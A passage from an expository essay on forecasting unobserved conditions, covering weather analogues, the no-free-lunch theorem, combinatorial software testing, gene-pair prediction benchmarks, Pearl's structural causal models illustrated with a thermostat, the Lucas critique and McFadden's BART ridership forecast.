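where $[D]$ is $D$ rounded down. Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, works through this for Lorenz's most famous model, a chaotic system of three variables with an effective dimension of about 2.05. The formula gives five readings. A list such as 7.66, 4.07, 6.26, 12.20 and 8.76, all values of the first variable, then does the work of all three, and the forecaster can search the record for similar lists. Popovich found a match to within a tenth of the variable's typical spread after 607 steps on average, and to within a twentieth after 1,636.

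Takens's theorem makes up for missing variables but not for a short record. The number of observations needed still grows exponentially with $D$, and Gammaitoni and Vulpiani say that the method breaks down in practice above five or six dimensions. The forecaster also has to know beforehand that the system is deterministic. In the 1980s, many researchers ignored these restrictions and claimed to have found simple chaos in short records of complicated systems. Cecconi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a reliable estimate of the dimension requires $42^D$ observations, or about 130 million for five dimensions.

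Popovich shows how such a mistake can arise. A standard calculation on 3,330 monthly sunspot counts gives a dimension of 2.26, which looks like evidence of a simple system. He compared how well analogues predict the real series and scrambled versions of it that keep the same frequencies but destroy any further pattern. The errors on the scrambled versions were only 1.2 times as large as those on the real series, so the analogues captured almost nothing beyond those frequencies. For a laser known to be chaotic, they were 3.9 times as large. The paper is a preprint by a single author, but both results agree with what specialists already believed about these data.

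### Cheaper analogues

Meteorologists use analogues today mainly because they stopped trying to match the whole hemisphere. In 1989 van den Dool matched only a limited area to forecast the weather at one spot 12 hours ahead. He usually found several good analogues, and the forecast tended to be more accurate when they agreed. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology similarly states that close matches are unlikely unless the forecaster studies a single variable within about 1,000 kilometres, or otherwise reduces the problem to three dimensions or fewer.

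A local search works because distant weather has little effect on one spot within 12 hours. The forecaster adds this fact about the atmosphere to the record by choosing which parts of the map to ignore. Treating each clock separately solves the seven-clock problem in the same way. A single hand returns to the same twentieth of its dial after about 20 observations, so the forecaster soon has all the analogues she needs. This assumes that the clocks do not affect each other. If they did, her forecasts could be wrong for combinations of positions she had never seen.

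Other savings come from using the matches better. Platzer and colleagues report that forecasters now usually reduce the number of dimensions before they search, and then use a few tens of analogues instead of only the best one. By their formula, the distance from the present state to the $k$-th best analogue in a record of $L$ independent states is about

$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{L}\right)^{1/d}$$

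where $d$ is the effective dimension near that state. In two dimensions, the fortieth-best analogue is about seven times as far away as the best. In seven dimensions, it is less than twice as far away, so a forecaster loses little by including it, and averaging over 40 cases reduces the noise.

She can also fit a straight line to the 40 cases. Suppose today is two degrees warmer than the average of the analogues, and each extra degree among them went with an extra 0.8 degrees the next day. She then adds 1.6 degrees to their average outcome. This correction lets her use mediocre analogues if the relationship is close to a straight line over the distance between them and today. That assumption is usually safer for small differences than for large ones, and in high dimensions the differences are large.

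Cecconi and colleagues argue that any method that works from a record "without any guess on the underlying dynamics" needs exponentially more data as the system's dimension grows. A learned predictor can work with a fairly weak guess. Baldovin and colleagues describe reservoir computing, in which a researcher feeds a system's past into a large, fixed neural network and trains only the connections to its output. The trained network then forecasts by taking each of its outputs as the next input. Such networks have predicted chaotic systems with many more dimensions than the method of analogues can handle, without being given those systems' equations. For very large systems, however, researchers gave separate networks different portions of the system, which assumes that what happens next in one portion depends mostly on what is nearby.

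## Assumptions that let a few observations stand for many

A forecaster who searches only the local weather map assumes that distant weather will not matter within 12 hours. Every prediction about an unobserved condition needs such an assumption. David Wolpert proved a version of this claim for methods that learn from data in the 1990s, and later reviewed it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

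### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp, and nobody can see the wiring. The switches have $2^3 = 8$ settings. A *function* here is one complete list of what the lamp does in all eight, and since the lamp can be lit or dark in each, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible functions. Someone tries five settings:

| A | B | C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | dark |
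| off | off | on | dark |
| off | on | off | dark |
| on | off | off | lit |
| on | off | on | lit |

Three settings remain untried, and the lamp could be lit or dark in each, whatever it did in the other five. So $2^3 = 8$ functions still fit the data. With all three switches on, the lamp lights in four of these functions and stays dark in the other four. The functions split just as evenly on the other two untried settings.

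Most people would guess that the lamp follows switch A. That guess is right about all three untried settings under one of the eight functions, about two settings under three functions, about one setting under another three, and about none under the last. On average, it is right about one and a half settings, the same as guessing the exact opposite or tossing a coin.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. If a system has $n$ conditions and $k$ possible responses, then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations of any $m$ conditions. At each unobserved condition, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions, a share of $1/k$, give any particular response. More observations reduce the number of functions that fit, but those that remain are still evenly split at every unobserved condition.

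Wolpert concludes from this that an analyst who picks the learning method that does worst in cross-validation will, averaged over all possible functions, predict unobserved conditions as well as one who picks the method that does best. Cross-validation is the usual way to compare learning methods, and a more thorough form of the held-out test that Breiman relied on. The analyst hides part of the data, fits each method to the rest, checks its predictions on the hidden part, and repeats this with different parts hidden. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct a function for which picking the worst method wins, and he cannot imagine a scientist who would prefer to do so. He argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world, and that nobody has yet managed to write this assumption down mathematically.

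### The reply that the world is not random

The standard reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that it gives every function equal weight, although some functions are more likely than others in the real world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Someone who considered all sequences of colours equally likely would have to expect a green sky tomorrow as much as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, add that equal weights amount to assuming that nobody can learn anything from observations, so it is no surprise that all learning methods then do equally well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems arise in the world and how well they suit a given method.

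The reply is surely right about our world, but it is a claim that does not follow from the five observations of the lamp. Wolpert accepts that real problems are not spread evenly over all functions, but answers that this alone is not enough to choose a method. The world's regularity might make it more likely that the lamp follows A, or equally that it lights when A is on and B is off, since both rules fit all five observations.

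Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of methods that prefer simple rules cannot by itself justify using them on new problems. They apply the same count again, treating each past problem as one observation and its full solution as the response. However many problems people have solved, every solution to the next one remains equally open. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for responding to 19 possible inputs. Each day the creatures receive one input, and those that respond wrongly die. After three days, all the survivors have a perfect record. But if the original population contained every rule equally often, they will do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth day. Natural selection could favour the right rule for new inputs only if the original population was already biased towards it.

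A learning method's *inductive bias* is its set of preferences among functions that fit the data equally well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) identify this bias with the functions a method tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data. Ebtekar and colleagues favour a bias towards functions that a short computer program can produce. They concede that a program's length depends on the programming language, so almost any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. To address this, they measure length relative to the information a person already has, which makes the bias depend on who is predicting.

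Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that no method that takes only data as input can succeed wherever some other method would. But many standard methods also take a second input, a set of candidate functions that the user has chosen for the problem. Mathematicians can prove that such a method does well relative to that set. The user still has to justify the set, but only for the system she is studying. An electrician, for example, can have good reasons to think that one switch controls the lamp, even though nobody has shown that nature in general is simple.

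### Four assumptions, applied to 40 factors

The full table for a system with 40 on/off factors has $2^{40}$ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. Scientists and engineers commonly make four assumptions, often in combination, to reduce this number.

One assumption is that few factors matter, which statisticians call *sparsity*. If only five of the 40 affect the response, and the tester knows which five, she needs 32 tests. If she doesn't know, there are 658,008 possible sets of five, but identifying the right one takes only about 20 more bits of information, so a modest number of further tests could be enough. The assumption tends to fail when a factor stayed the same throughout the observations. In the blood-pressure trial, nobody took an antifungal, so the records would look the same whether or not antifungals change the drug's effect. Bar-Yam makes a similar complaint about laboratory biology,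 where experimenters control the surroundings. This makes the results easier to repeat, but the experimenter learns nothing about the effects of the factors she held constant.

Another assumption is *smoothness*, which means that similar conditions give similar responses. It lets a company that has tested 20 mg and 40 mg predict the effect of 30 mg. With many factors, though, smoothness alone helps little. In the 40-factor system, each condition's nearest neighbours are the 40 conditions that differ from it in a single factor. Even if every test also revealed the responses of all 40 neighbours, covering every condition would take at least 27 billion tests. Good weather analogues are rare for much the same reason.

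The assumption that a system responds smoothly fails at thresholds. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, mention the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket. It flew with a greater horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 had, and its software failed to convert a number from one format to another. The software's behavior at lower velocities gave no sign that the conversion would fail at a higher one.

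The tester could instead assume that factors interact only in small groups. Two factors *interact* if the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. If factors act only singly and in pairs, the response is

$$y = b_0 + \sum_{i} b_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} x_i x_j$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if factor $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is one starting level $b_0$, 40 single effects $b_i$ and 780 pairwise effects $b_{ij}$, which makes 821 coefficients. If measurements are exact, 821 tests are enough to find them: one with everything off, 40 with one factor on, and 780 with two factors on. The tester can then calculate the response to any of the 1.1 trillion conditions, including the one with all 40 factors on.

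That last calculation is a very long extrapolation, and small errors in the 821 coefficients would add up. A worse problem is that none of the tests would reveal an effect that appears only when three particular factors are on. She could test all 9,880 groups of three to look for such effects, but she would then have to assume that no effect requires four.

Finally, the tester can assume *modularity*, meaning that the system divides into separate parts. If it has four independent parts with ten inputs each, she can try all 1,024 settings of each part, for a total of 4,096 tests. This is more than 821, but the ten inputs within a part can now interact in any way. She must observe each part's response separately or know how the four responses combine. Bar-Yam notes that chip designers who divide a chip into modules must also be able to test how the modules join.

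Modularity fails when supposedly separate parts affect each other. Kuhn and colleagues cite the warship USS Yorktown, where somebody entered a zero in a database field. The software tried to divide by it, and the error crashed the ship's local network and left the ship unable to operate. An engineer testing the ship's other systems without the database might have found nothing wrong with them.

### How many settings it takes to make software fail

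In software, engineers can check the assumption about small groups because they can often work out which settings triggered a failure. If the controller of a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, two settings are involved. Kuhn and colleagues counted the settings involved in each failure in 329 error reports from a large system that NASA was developing to manage scientific data, and compared the results with earlier counts.

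One of the earlier counts used 15 years of medical device recalls. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 per cent of the 109 failures that were described in enough detail to tell which settings were involved. The most complex failure needed a combination of four settings. In early releases of a web browser and a web server, more than 70 per cent of the documented failures needed only one or two settings, and none needed more than six. Across all the software reviewed, including NASA's, the maximum was between four and six.

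This finding lets testers run far fewer tests, because each test covers many combinations. A device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has $10^{20}$ possible conditions. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the inputs, and each choice has 10,000 combinations of values, which makes over 48 million combinations to cover. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers one combination for each of the 4,845 choices. If no test repeated a combination, 10,000 tests would cover them all. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20,000 would be realistic. Covering only the combinations of two inputs takes about 180 tests.

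Later counts are consistent with this. Teaching slides from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian computer-security centre, show ten sets of failure data in which no failure involved more than six variables. NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, puts the evidence at "thousands of failure reports" in *Our Research Program*.

These records are limited to failures that somebody triggered and diagnosed. A fault that requires a specific combination of 20 on/off settings, each equally likely to be on or off, would appear in about one in a million conditions and may never reach a database. In the medical study, 233 of the 342 recalls came with too little information to count the factors involved. Those recalls may well have involved more factors, since *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* indicates that bugs that are difficult to reproduce involve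 more interacting factors. Programs small enough to test completely provide better evidence. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, reports that in several studies, tests covering all groups of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. NIST still says only that "all or nearly all" failures involve six factors or fewer.

The slides from SBA Research also offer a partial explanation. In 7,685 expressions from the "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software, the number of conditions has a similar distribution to the number of settings involved in failures. A programmer who writes "if altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2" makes the software's behavior depend on two settings together, and programmers seldom write such statements with ten conditions. This is a reason to expect small groups of settings to matter in other software that people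 write in the same way, but it doesn't apply to a cell or an economy.

The result also depends on what counts as a factor. If each number in a division is one factor, the Pentium's division error was only a two-factor failure, but testing all pairs of values would have meant testing every division. Kuhn and colleagues say their method suits variables with few values. For other variables, testers have to sort the values into classes and assume that the software treats all values in a class alike, which is again a form of smoothness. They also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events.

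### Predicting the effect of two genes at once

Biologists face the same problem when they change the activity of genes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million pairs, too many to measure the effect of changing each pair. Several groups have trained neural networks to predict these effects. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven of these networks. Five were foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, here mostly from millions of cells, and then adapted to particular tasks.

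The data came from an earlier experiment on a line of human cancer cells. The experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes, and measured the effect of each change on 19,264 genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fitted the models to all 100 single changes and 62 of the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They did this five times, dividing the pairs at random each time.

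For comparison, they used a formula that simply adds the two single effects:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the activity levels after changing gene A or gene B alone, and $y_0$ is the level in untouched cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If changing A doubles the activity of a third gene and changing B triples it, the formula predicts that changing both will raise it sixfold. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did on the 1,000 most active genes.

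But the genes do interact. Among the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the researchers found 5,035 (about 4 per cent) where the response differed clearly from the sum. The additive formula cannot predict any of these interactions, so a more flexible model should have an advantage here. Yet none of the seven models detected interactions better than a baseline that predicts no change from untouched cells. That baseline implies some interactions because it disagrees with the sum wherever the single effects are large. The models mostly predicted that two genes would have less effect together than the sum. They rarely predicted a stronger joint effect, and were seldom correct when they did.

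So the additive assumption gives good predictions on average but cannot help someone looking for two genes with an unexpectedly strong joint effect. The neural networks had only 62 pairs from which to learn interactions, so the comparison does not show that such networks cannot learn them. It also did not cover healthy tissue, because all four data sets in the study came from cancer cell lines. The researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple error in running the models less likely.

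In another test, the models had to predict the effects of changing single genes that nobody had changed in the training data. Only a linear model that used results from similar experiments on a different cell line consistently beat the others. Those results improved predictions more than what the foundation models had learned from millions of cells.

This contradicts some earlier claims. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS, one of the seven models, outperformed the alternatives, which for single genes were another neural network, a prediction of no change, and a method based on networks of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suspect that some comparisons of this kind were too easy. They found that none of the deep-learning models consistently beat a plain average of the training data.

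*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method beat the best neural networks, and *Systema* found that averages performed about as well as three established models on ten data sets. But *PerturBench* (2024) objected that several of the critical studies, including an early version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, judged the models by mean squared error alone. The published version of that study adds a correlation measure and reaches the same overall result. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* mentions newer comparisons with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported another success for simple methods, although on the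 different task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

### Whether such assumptions explain anything

The no-free-lunch theorem supports Bar-Yam's claim that strict empiricism always involves models, but a model in his broad sense can include very little about the system it describes. The additive formula for genes leaves out proteins and how one gene affects another, and it would work just as well for two successive discounts on a price. It is not an explanatory model, because it does not represent what produces the responses.

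A thin assumption comes closer to an explanation when we can say why it holds. The limit of six settings in software came from counting past failures, and Hume would have asked why it should hold for the next program. The comparison with "if" statements gives a partial reason, and it also suggests where the limit might fail, such as in programs with unusually long lists of conditions. Modularity can be even better supported, if an engineer can open the machine and check that nothing connects the parts. The additive formula is wrong for about 4 per cent of the gene responses, and it gives no way to tell which ones.

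A tester can partly check thin assumptions against new observations. Suppose she has fitted the 821 coefficients and tests the equation on 300 random groups of three factors. If it predicts all 300 correctly, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails for fewer than one group in 100. It could still fail for almost 100 of the 9,880 groups, and she wouldn't know which ones. If she knew how the factors produce their effects, she could at least choose which groups to test first.

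## How a causal model reaches conditions nobody has observed

A causal model represents what produces a system's behavior, unlike the formula that adds up the effects of two genes. People can therefore use a causal model to predict what will happen when they change a part of the system that has always worked the same way. A heated house is a simple example.

### A house with a thermostat

A thermostat keeps a house at 20 °C by burning more fuel on colder days. The owner has these records:

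| Outdoor temperature | Units of fuel per day | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 10 | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 5 | 20 °C |
| 20 °C | 0 | 20 °C |

Suppose each unit of fuel makes a house 2 degrees warmer than the air outside, but the owner doesn't know this. She wants to save money, so she checks how indoor temperature has varied with fuel use. The house was at 20 °C whether she burned ten units, five or none. A flat line fits these points perfectly, and it predicts that the house would stay at 20 °C if she turned off the heating on a freezing day.

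Economists credit the thermostat example to Milton Friedman. In the economist Nick Rowe's version, which *Milton Friedman's Thermostat Analogy* (2019) relays, fuel use falls as the weather warms, while indoor temperature is correlated with neither. Someone who doesn't know what a furnace does might conclude from these correlations that burning fuel makes the weather colder.

The owner can do better with some basic physics. The temperature of a house settles where the house loses heat as fast as the furnace supplies it. Let $O$ be the outdoor temperature, $I$ the indoor temperature and $F$ the fuel. If each unit of fuel supplies an amount of heat $h$, and the house loses an amount $U$ for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, then $hF = U(I - O)$. Rearranging gives

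$$I = O + kF, \qquad k = \frac{h}{U}$$

The only unknown is $k$. The freezing day gives $20 = 0 + 10k$, so $k$ is 2, and the 10 °C day gives the same value. The warm day fits any value of $k$ because the furnace was off. The owner can now enter a condition that is not in her records, a freezing day with no fuel, and the equation gives 0 °C indoors.

She could not have got this answer from the records alone. Suppose she fits a more flexible equation, $I = a + bO + cF$, and estimates all three numbers from the data. For any value of $b$, it fits every row perfectly if $a = 20 - 20b$ and $c = 2b$. Setting $b = 0$ gives the flat line, $b = 1$ gives the heat-balance equation, and $b = 0.5$ gives $I = 10 + 0.5O + F$. For a freezing day without fuel, these equations predict 20 °C, 0 °C and 10 °C respectively. She can reject all but the heat-balance equation only because she already knows that an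 unheated house ends up as cold as the air outside. *Negotiating a Future that is not like the Past* (Elsenbroich and Badham, 2022) quotes a slogan for this, "no causes in, no causes out", from Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie.

A worse thermostat would have given her more informative records. Suppose that on one 10 °C day the heating had burned six units instead of five, and the house had reached 22 °C. The extra unit would have added two degrees, so $c$ must be 2, which makes $b = 1$ and $a = 0$. The statistician Cosma Shalizi works through the general case in a blog post, *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). As long as the control is imperfect, an ordinary regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and heating recovers both effects, given enough data.

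This also relies on an assumption, built into Shalizi's equations, that the thermostat's errors are unrelated to anything else that affects the indoor temperature. If it burned the sixth unit because a guest had left a window open, and the house stayed at 20 °C, the same calculation would wrongly show that fuel has no effect.

### Structural causal models

The owner followed steps that work for many other systems. She chose the variables, stated what determines each one, and used the records to estimate a number she expected to stay constant. Then she changed one part of the system and derived the result.

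The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general form for such reasoning. A *structural causal model* consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes, and a probability distribution for the causes that the model leaves unexplained. If the thermostat responds to the outdoor temperature, as in Shalizi's version, the model of the house on days up to 20 °C is

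$$\begin{aligned} O &:= \text{set by the weather} \\ F &:= (20 - O)/2 \\ I &:= O + 2F \end{aligned}$$

The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and not the reverse. We could use algebra to rewrite the second line as $O = 20 - 2F$, but burning less fuel does not make the weather warmer.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. To represent one, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value and leave the other equations unchanged. If the owner turns off the heating, the second line becomes $F := 0$, and the third then gives an indoor temperature equal to the outdoor one. Pearl writes this as $do(F = 0)$ to distinguish it from observing that $F$ is 0. The house was at 20 °C on every recorded day without fuel, but that was because the thermostat shut off the fuel only in warm weather, and turning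 off the heating by hand does not change the weather.

The method depends on *invariance*, which means that a relationship stays the same when conditions change. Both $I = 20$ and $I = O + 2F$ hold for every recorded day, but only the second still holds after the owner turns off the heating.

A relationship can be invariant under some changes but not others. For example, new insulation would change the figure of 2 degrees per unit. Someone who knows only that figure cannot predict the new one, but someone who knows that $k = h/U$ can. If the insulation halves the heat loss $U$, then $k$ doubles to 4, and five units will keep the house at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. A more detailed model is worth having when it covers changes that a simpler one cannot.

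Random assignment in a drug trial is an intervention in this sense. Normally a doctor's judgement and the severity of the illness determine who takes a drug, but the trial replaces them with chance. This lets a company measure the drug's effect without knowing how it works. Elsenbroich and Badham, again following Cartwright and Hardie, stress that getting from "it worked" in a trial to "it will work" somewhere else takes much more work.

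### What observation alone leaves open

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. The first is about which things occur together. For example, if the fuel meter shows five units, it is probably 10 °C outside. The second is about interventions, such as turning off the heating. The third and hardest is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose it was 10 °C outside yesterday and the furnace burned five units, but the house reached 21 °C because sunshine added a degree. With only three units, the house would have reached $10 + 6 + 1 = 17$ °C. To work this out, the owner needs both the equation and yesterday's extra degree.

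Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, complete knowledge at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost all" here means that the exceptions have a total probability of zero under any smooth way of choosing a model at random. In particular, observational data do not in general determine the effects of interventions. This also limits attempts to predict AI agents from their past behaviour.

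A second house shows why. All the heat from its furnace escapes up the chimney, but for every unit of fuel the furnace burns, the thermostat also runs an electric heater for an hour, which warms the house by 2 degrees. If nobody has recorded the electricity, the two houses have identical records, however many years they cover. Yet if the fuel is cut off on a freezing day, the first house drops to 0 °C while the second stays at 20 °C.

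The owner of the second house would calculate the same 2 degrees per unit from her records, and her prediction would be 20 degrees too low. More records from normal operation would not help, because the heater would never be on while the furnace was off. She would have to inspect the furnace, or shut it off once and see what happens.

Despite the theorem, researchers can calculate many causal effects from observational data, as Shalizi does for his imperfect thermostat, if they make suitable assumptions about which variables affect which. But they cannot get those assumptions from the data they are analysing.

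### Economies that respond to policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument against the large statistical models that governments then used to choose economic policies. The relationships in these models resulted from decisions people had made under past policies. Lucas argued that people would decide differently under a new policy, which would change the relationships. Ragnar Frisch had made the same argument in 1938 and Trygve Haavelmo in 1944, but economists now call it the *Lucas critique*.

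It applies, for instance, to the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

$$\text{unemployment} = 6 - (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

in per cent. Unexpectedly high prices lead firms to hire more people, but prices they saw coming do not. If everyone expects 2 per cent inflation throughout the period on record, the data show that unemployment equals 8 minus inflation. A government might read off that 4 per cent inflation would buy 4 per cent unemployment. If it permanently raises inflation to 4 per cent, this works until people come to expect it. Then unemployment returns to 6 per cent, and the country is left with the higher inflation.

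Lucas wanted economists to model what he thought would stay the same under a new policy, such as people's preferences, the available technology and limits on resources, and to derive behaviour from these. Economists call the numbers that describe preferences, technology and resource limits "deep" or "structural" parameters.

The main reply is that structural parameters may shift too. In the invented example, a point of surprise inflation always lowers unemployment by one point, but firms that have often been surprised may start watching prices more closely, which would reduce the effect of a surprise. Preferences may not be constant either. The standard theory assumes that they are stable and do not depend on which options are available, but Daniel McFadden (2001) writes in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish version of his Nobel lecture, that experiments in psychology are forcing economists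 to modify it.

The reply does not justify the old models, but it does mean that economists need evidence that a parameter is constant and can't simply call it structural. A relationship that is not structural can still be good enough to predict the effects of a small change. If inflation rises briefly and nobody adjusts their expectations, the crude equation will still predict unemployment correctly.

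### Forecasting the use of a railway before it existed

McFadden's own best-known forecast relied on preferences staying constant. In the early 1970s, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, was being built. As ACCESS Magazine (2016) recounts, its planners hoped to get commuters out of their cars, and McFadden, who had never worked on transport, saw a chance to test his ideas about consumer choice. He wanted to predict how many people would commute on a railway that nobody had used yet.

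Planners at the time mostly used "gravity models", which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and falls with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) complains that it is very hard to get relevant answers about a new railway or a rerouted bus from these models.

He modelled the choices of individual commuters instead. Each way of getting to work has a score $V$, which depends on its cost, the time it takes and similar attributes. The probability that a person chooses option $i$ is

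$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options open to that person. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, explains the details in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). The researchers estimated how much each attribute matters from the choices of 771 workers before BART, who could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus that they reached on foot or by car. Every extra minute of walking per day lowered an option's score by 0.0689, so ten extra minutes roughly halved the odds of choosing it over another option. To predict the use of BART, they described it by the same attributes and added it to the list.

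The forecast assumes that commuters dislike a minute of walking as much after BART opens as before. The formula also implies that a new option does not change the relative odds of the existing ones. A commuter who is four times as likely to drive alone as to take the bus remains so after BART opens, although BART might attract a larger share of bus passengers than of drivers. Train says the forecast would have been impossible without this property.

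In his Nobel lecture, McFadden reports that the model predicted BART would carry 6.3 per cent of journeys to work, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. The official 1973 forecast had been about 15 per cent. McFadden says it was based loosely on a gravity model, with "a dollop of BART boosterism".

McFadden says in the lecture that his group was lucky to come so close, given its standard errors, and in the 2002 article that it was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, which made car and bus access to the stations seem less important than it turned out to be. It also overestimated bus use, and it could not predict individuals' choices with much accuracy. It had given the 39 people in the sample who took BART an average probability of only about 29 per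 cent of doing so.

Train's earlier paper contains a much less accurate forecast. Adding up his figures by means of transport gives these percentages:

| | Full model, predicted | Actual | Without walking to BART, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

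The full model predicted almost twice the actual use of BART. It predicted that people would walk to a BART station on 7.5 per cent of journeys, but the actual figure was 0.6 per cent, or four people. Train then removed the walk-to-BART option, along with the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares.

The recalculated shares match those McFadden reports for every means of transport. The sample sizes also match, because if four people were 0.63 per cent of the sample, it had about 635 members, and removing them leaves 631, the number in McFadden's lecture. So the famous 6.3 per cent almost certainly comes from removing the model's worst prediction after the outcome was known. McFadden does not mention this when he presents the figure. The figure also describes people surveyed after BART opened, so nobody could have calculated it before then, although the estimates behind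 it date from before the opening.

The full model's prediction of 12.3 per cent is still only slightly better than the official 15. Its prediction for people who drove to a BART station is better evidence for the method. Once walking there was no longer an option, the model predicted 5.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 5.2. That prediction was based on choices about cars and buses, before anyone had commuted by driving to BART.

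Because the model had separate parts, Train could also look for the source of the error. He tried two models without the assumption about relative odds, and they still overestimated public transport use by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original. He found no significant evidence that people valued a minute of walking to a train differently from a minute of walking to a bus. But some unmeasured factor made walking to BART less attractive than walking to a bus, and the forecast had assumed no such difference.

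The input data also contained a mistake. The researchers had taken walking times from a simulation of the network planned for 1980 and removed the bus lines that did not exist yet, but they had not lengthened the walks to match. This made buses look too convenient. Train calls his conclusions tentative because he was still preparing better data.

### How causal models fail

A model with the wrong mechanism can fit well, as the house with the useless furnace shows, and can even predict well for a while. McFadden doubts that people pursue their interests as consistently as his theory assumes. For example, they react more strongly to a parking charge than to wear on their car, which is a less visible expense. He thinks simple forecasts are often roughly right anyway, because people learn rules that protect them from obvious mistakes. By his account, people's perceptions are least reliable when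 they choose among unfamiliar options, so his explanation gives the least reason to trust forecasts about new options, such as a railway that has just opened.

Several mechanisms can also fit the same data equally well, which Elsenbroich and Badham call *equifinality*. Badham helped develop JuSt-Social, a simulation that planners in North East England used during the Covid pandemic to estimate the need for hospital beds. Simulated people move at random, infect others who come close, and then recover or die. The planners represented restrictions by making the simulated people less active, and adjusted the settings until simulated hospital admissions resembled the real ones.

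After that much adjustment, a good match is weak evidence that the simulation has the right causes. Suppose admissions fall partly because people meet less and partly because more of them are immune. Different mixtures of the two could produce the same curve but lead to very different numbers of admissions once people start meeting again. To choose between them, the planners would need a measurement that would differ from one mixture to another, such as blood tests for immunity. Elsenbroich and Badham say that such simulations produce "justified stories", meaning plausible futures that nobody should expect to occur exactly. That restriction is sensible, but a hospital manager still has to decide how many beds to prepare.

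A constant can change without warning. If a broken window doubles the house's heat loss, each unit of fuel adds only 1 degree instead of 2, and ten units on a 0 °C day keep the house at 10 °C. A model can also omit a limit that nobody has reached yet. At −10 °C the thermostat equation gives 15 units of fuel, but if the furnace can burn at most 12 a day, the house will reach only 14 °C. The owner could not have learned of this limit from her records, because the furnace had never burned more than ten units a day.

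Finally, a correct model can give a wrong prediction because of small errors in its inputs. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 102,000 in 30 days. If they double every four days, 100 cases become only about 18,000. Starting with 200 cases instead of 100 doubles both figures, so a planner who has missed half the early infections will prepare for only half the patients who will come.

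The house is much less sensitive to its starting conditions. Whether it starts the day at 15 °C or 20 °C, it settles at the same temperature for a given amount of fuel and outdoor temperature. The weather is chaotic, so it is highly sensitive to its starting conditions. But meteorologists can still use the equations behind their daily forecasts to predict that San Francisco will have more hours of daylight heating in July than in January, because that depends on the position of the Sun and not on today's weather.

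## Testing a model against new observations

A causal model can fit every past record and still have the wrong mechanism, an outdated constant or a missing limit. Detecting such faults requires comparing the model's predictions with new observations. Bar-Yam thinks this is the proper use of observations when a system can meet far more conditions than anyone can record. He writes that a single observation "can only serve as a test of the model" and cannot represent the system's response.

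The word "only" is too strong, because the owner of the heated house also used observations to estimate how much a unit of fuel warms it. When a condition recurs, as Bar-Yam concedes it may in a computer chip, the system's past response is a direct guide to its next one. But he is right that a new observation is far more useful to someone with a model than to someone with a table.

### One reading of a drug's removal

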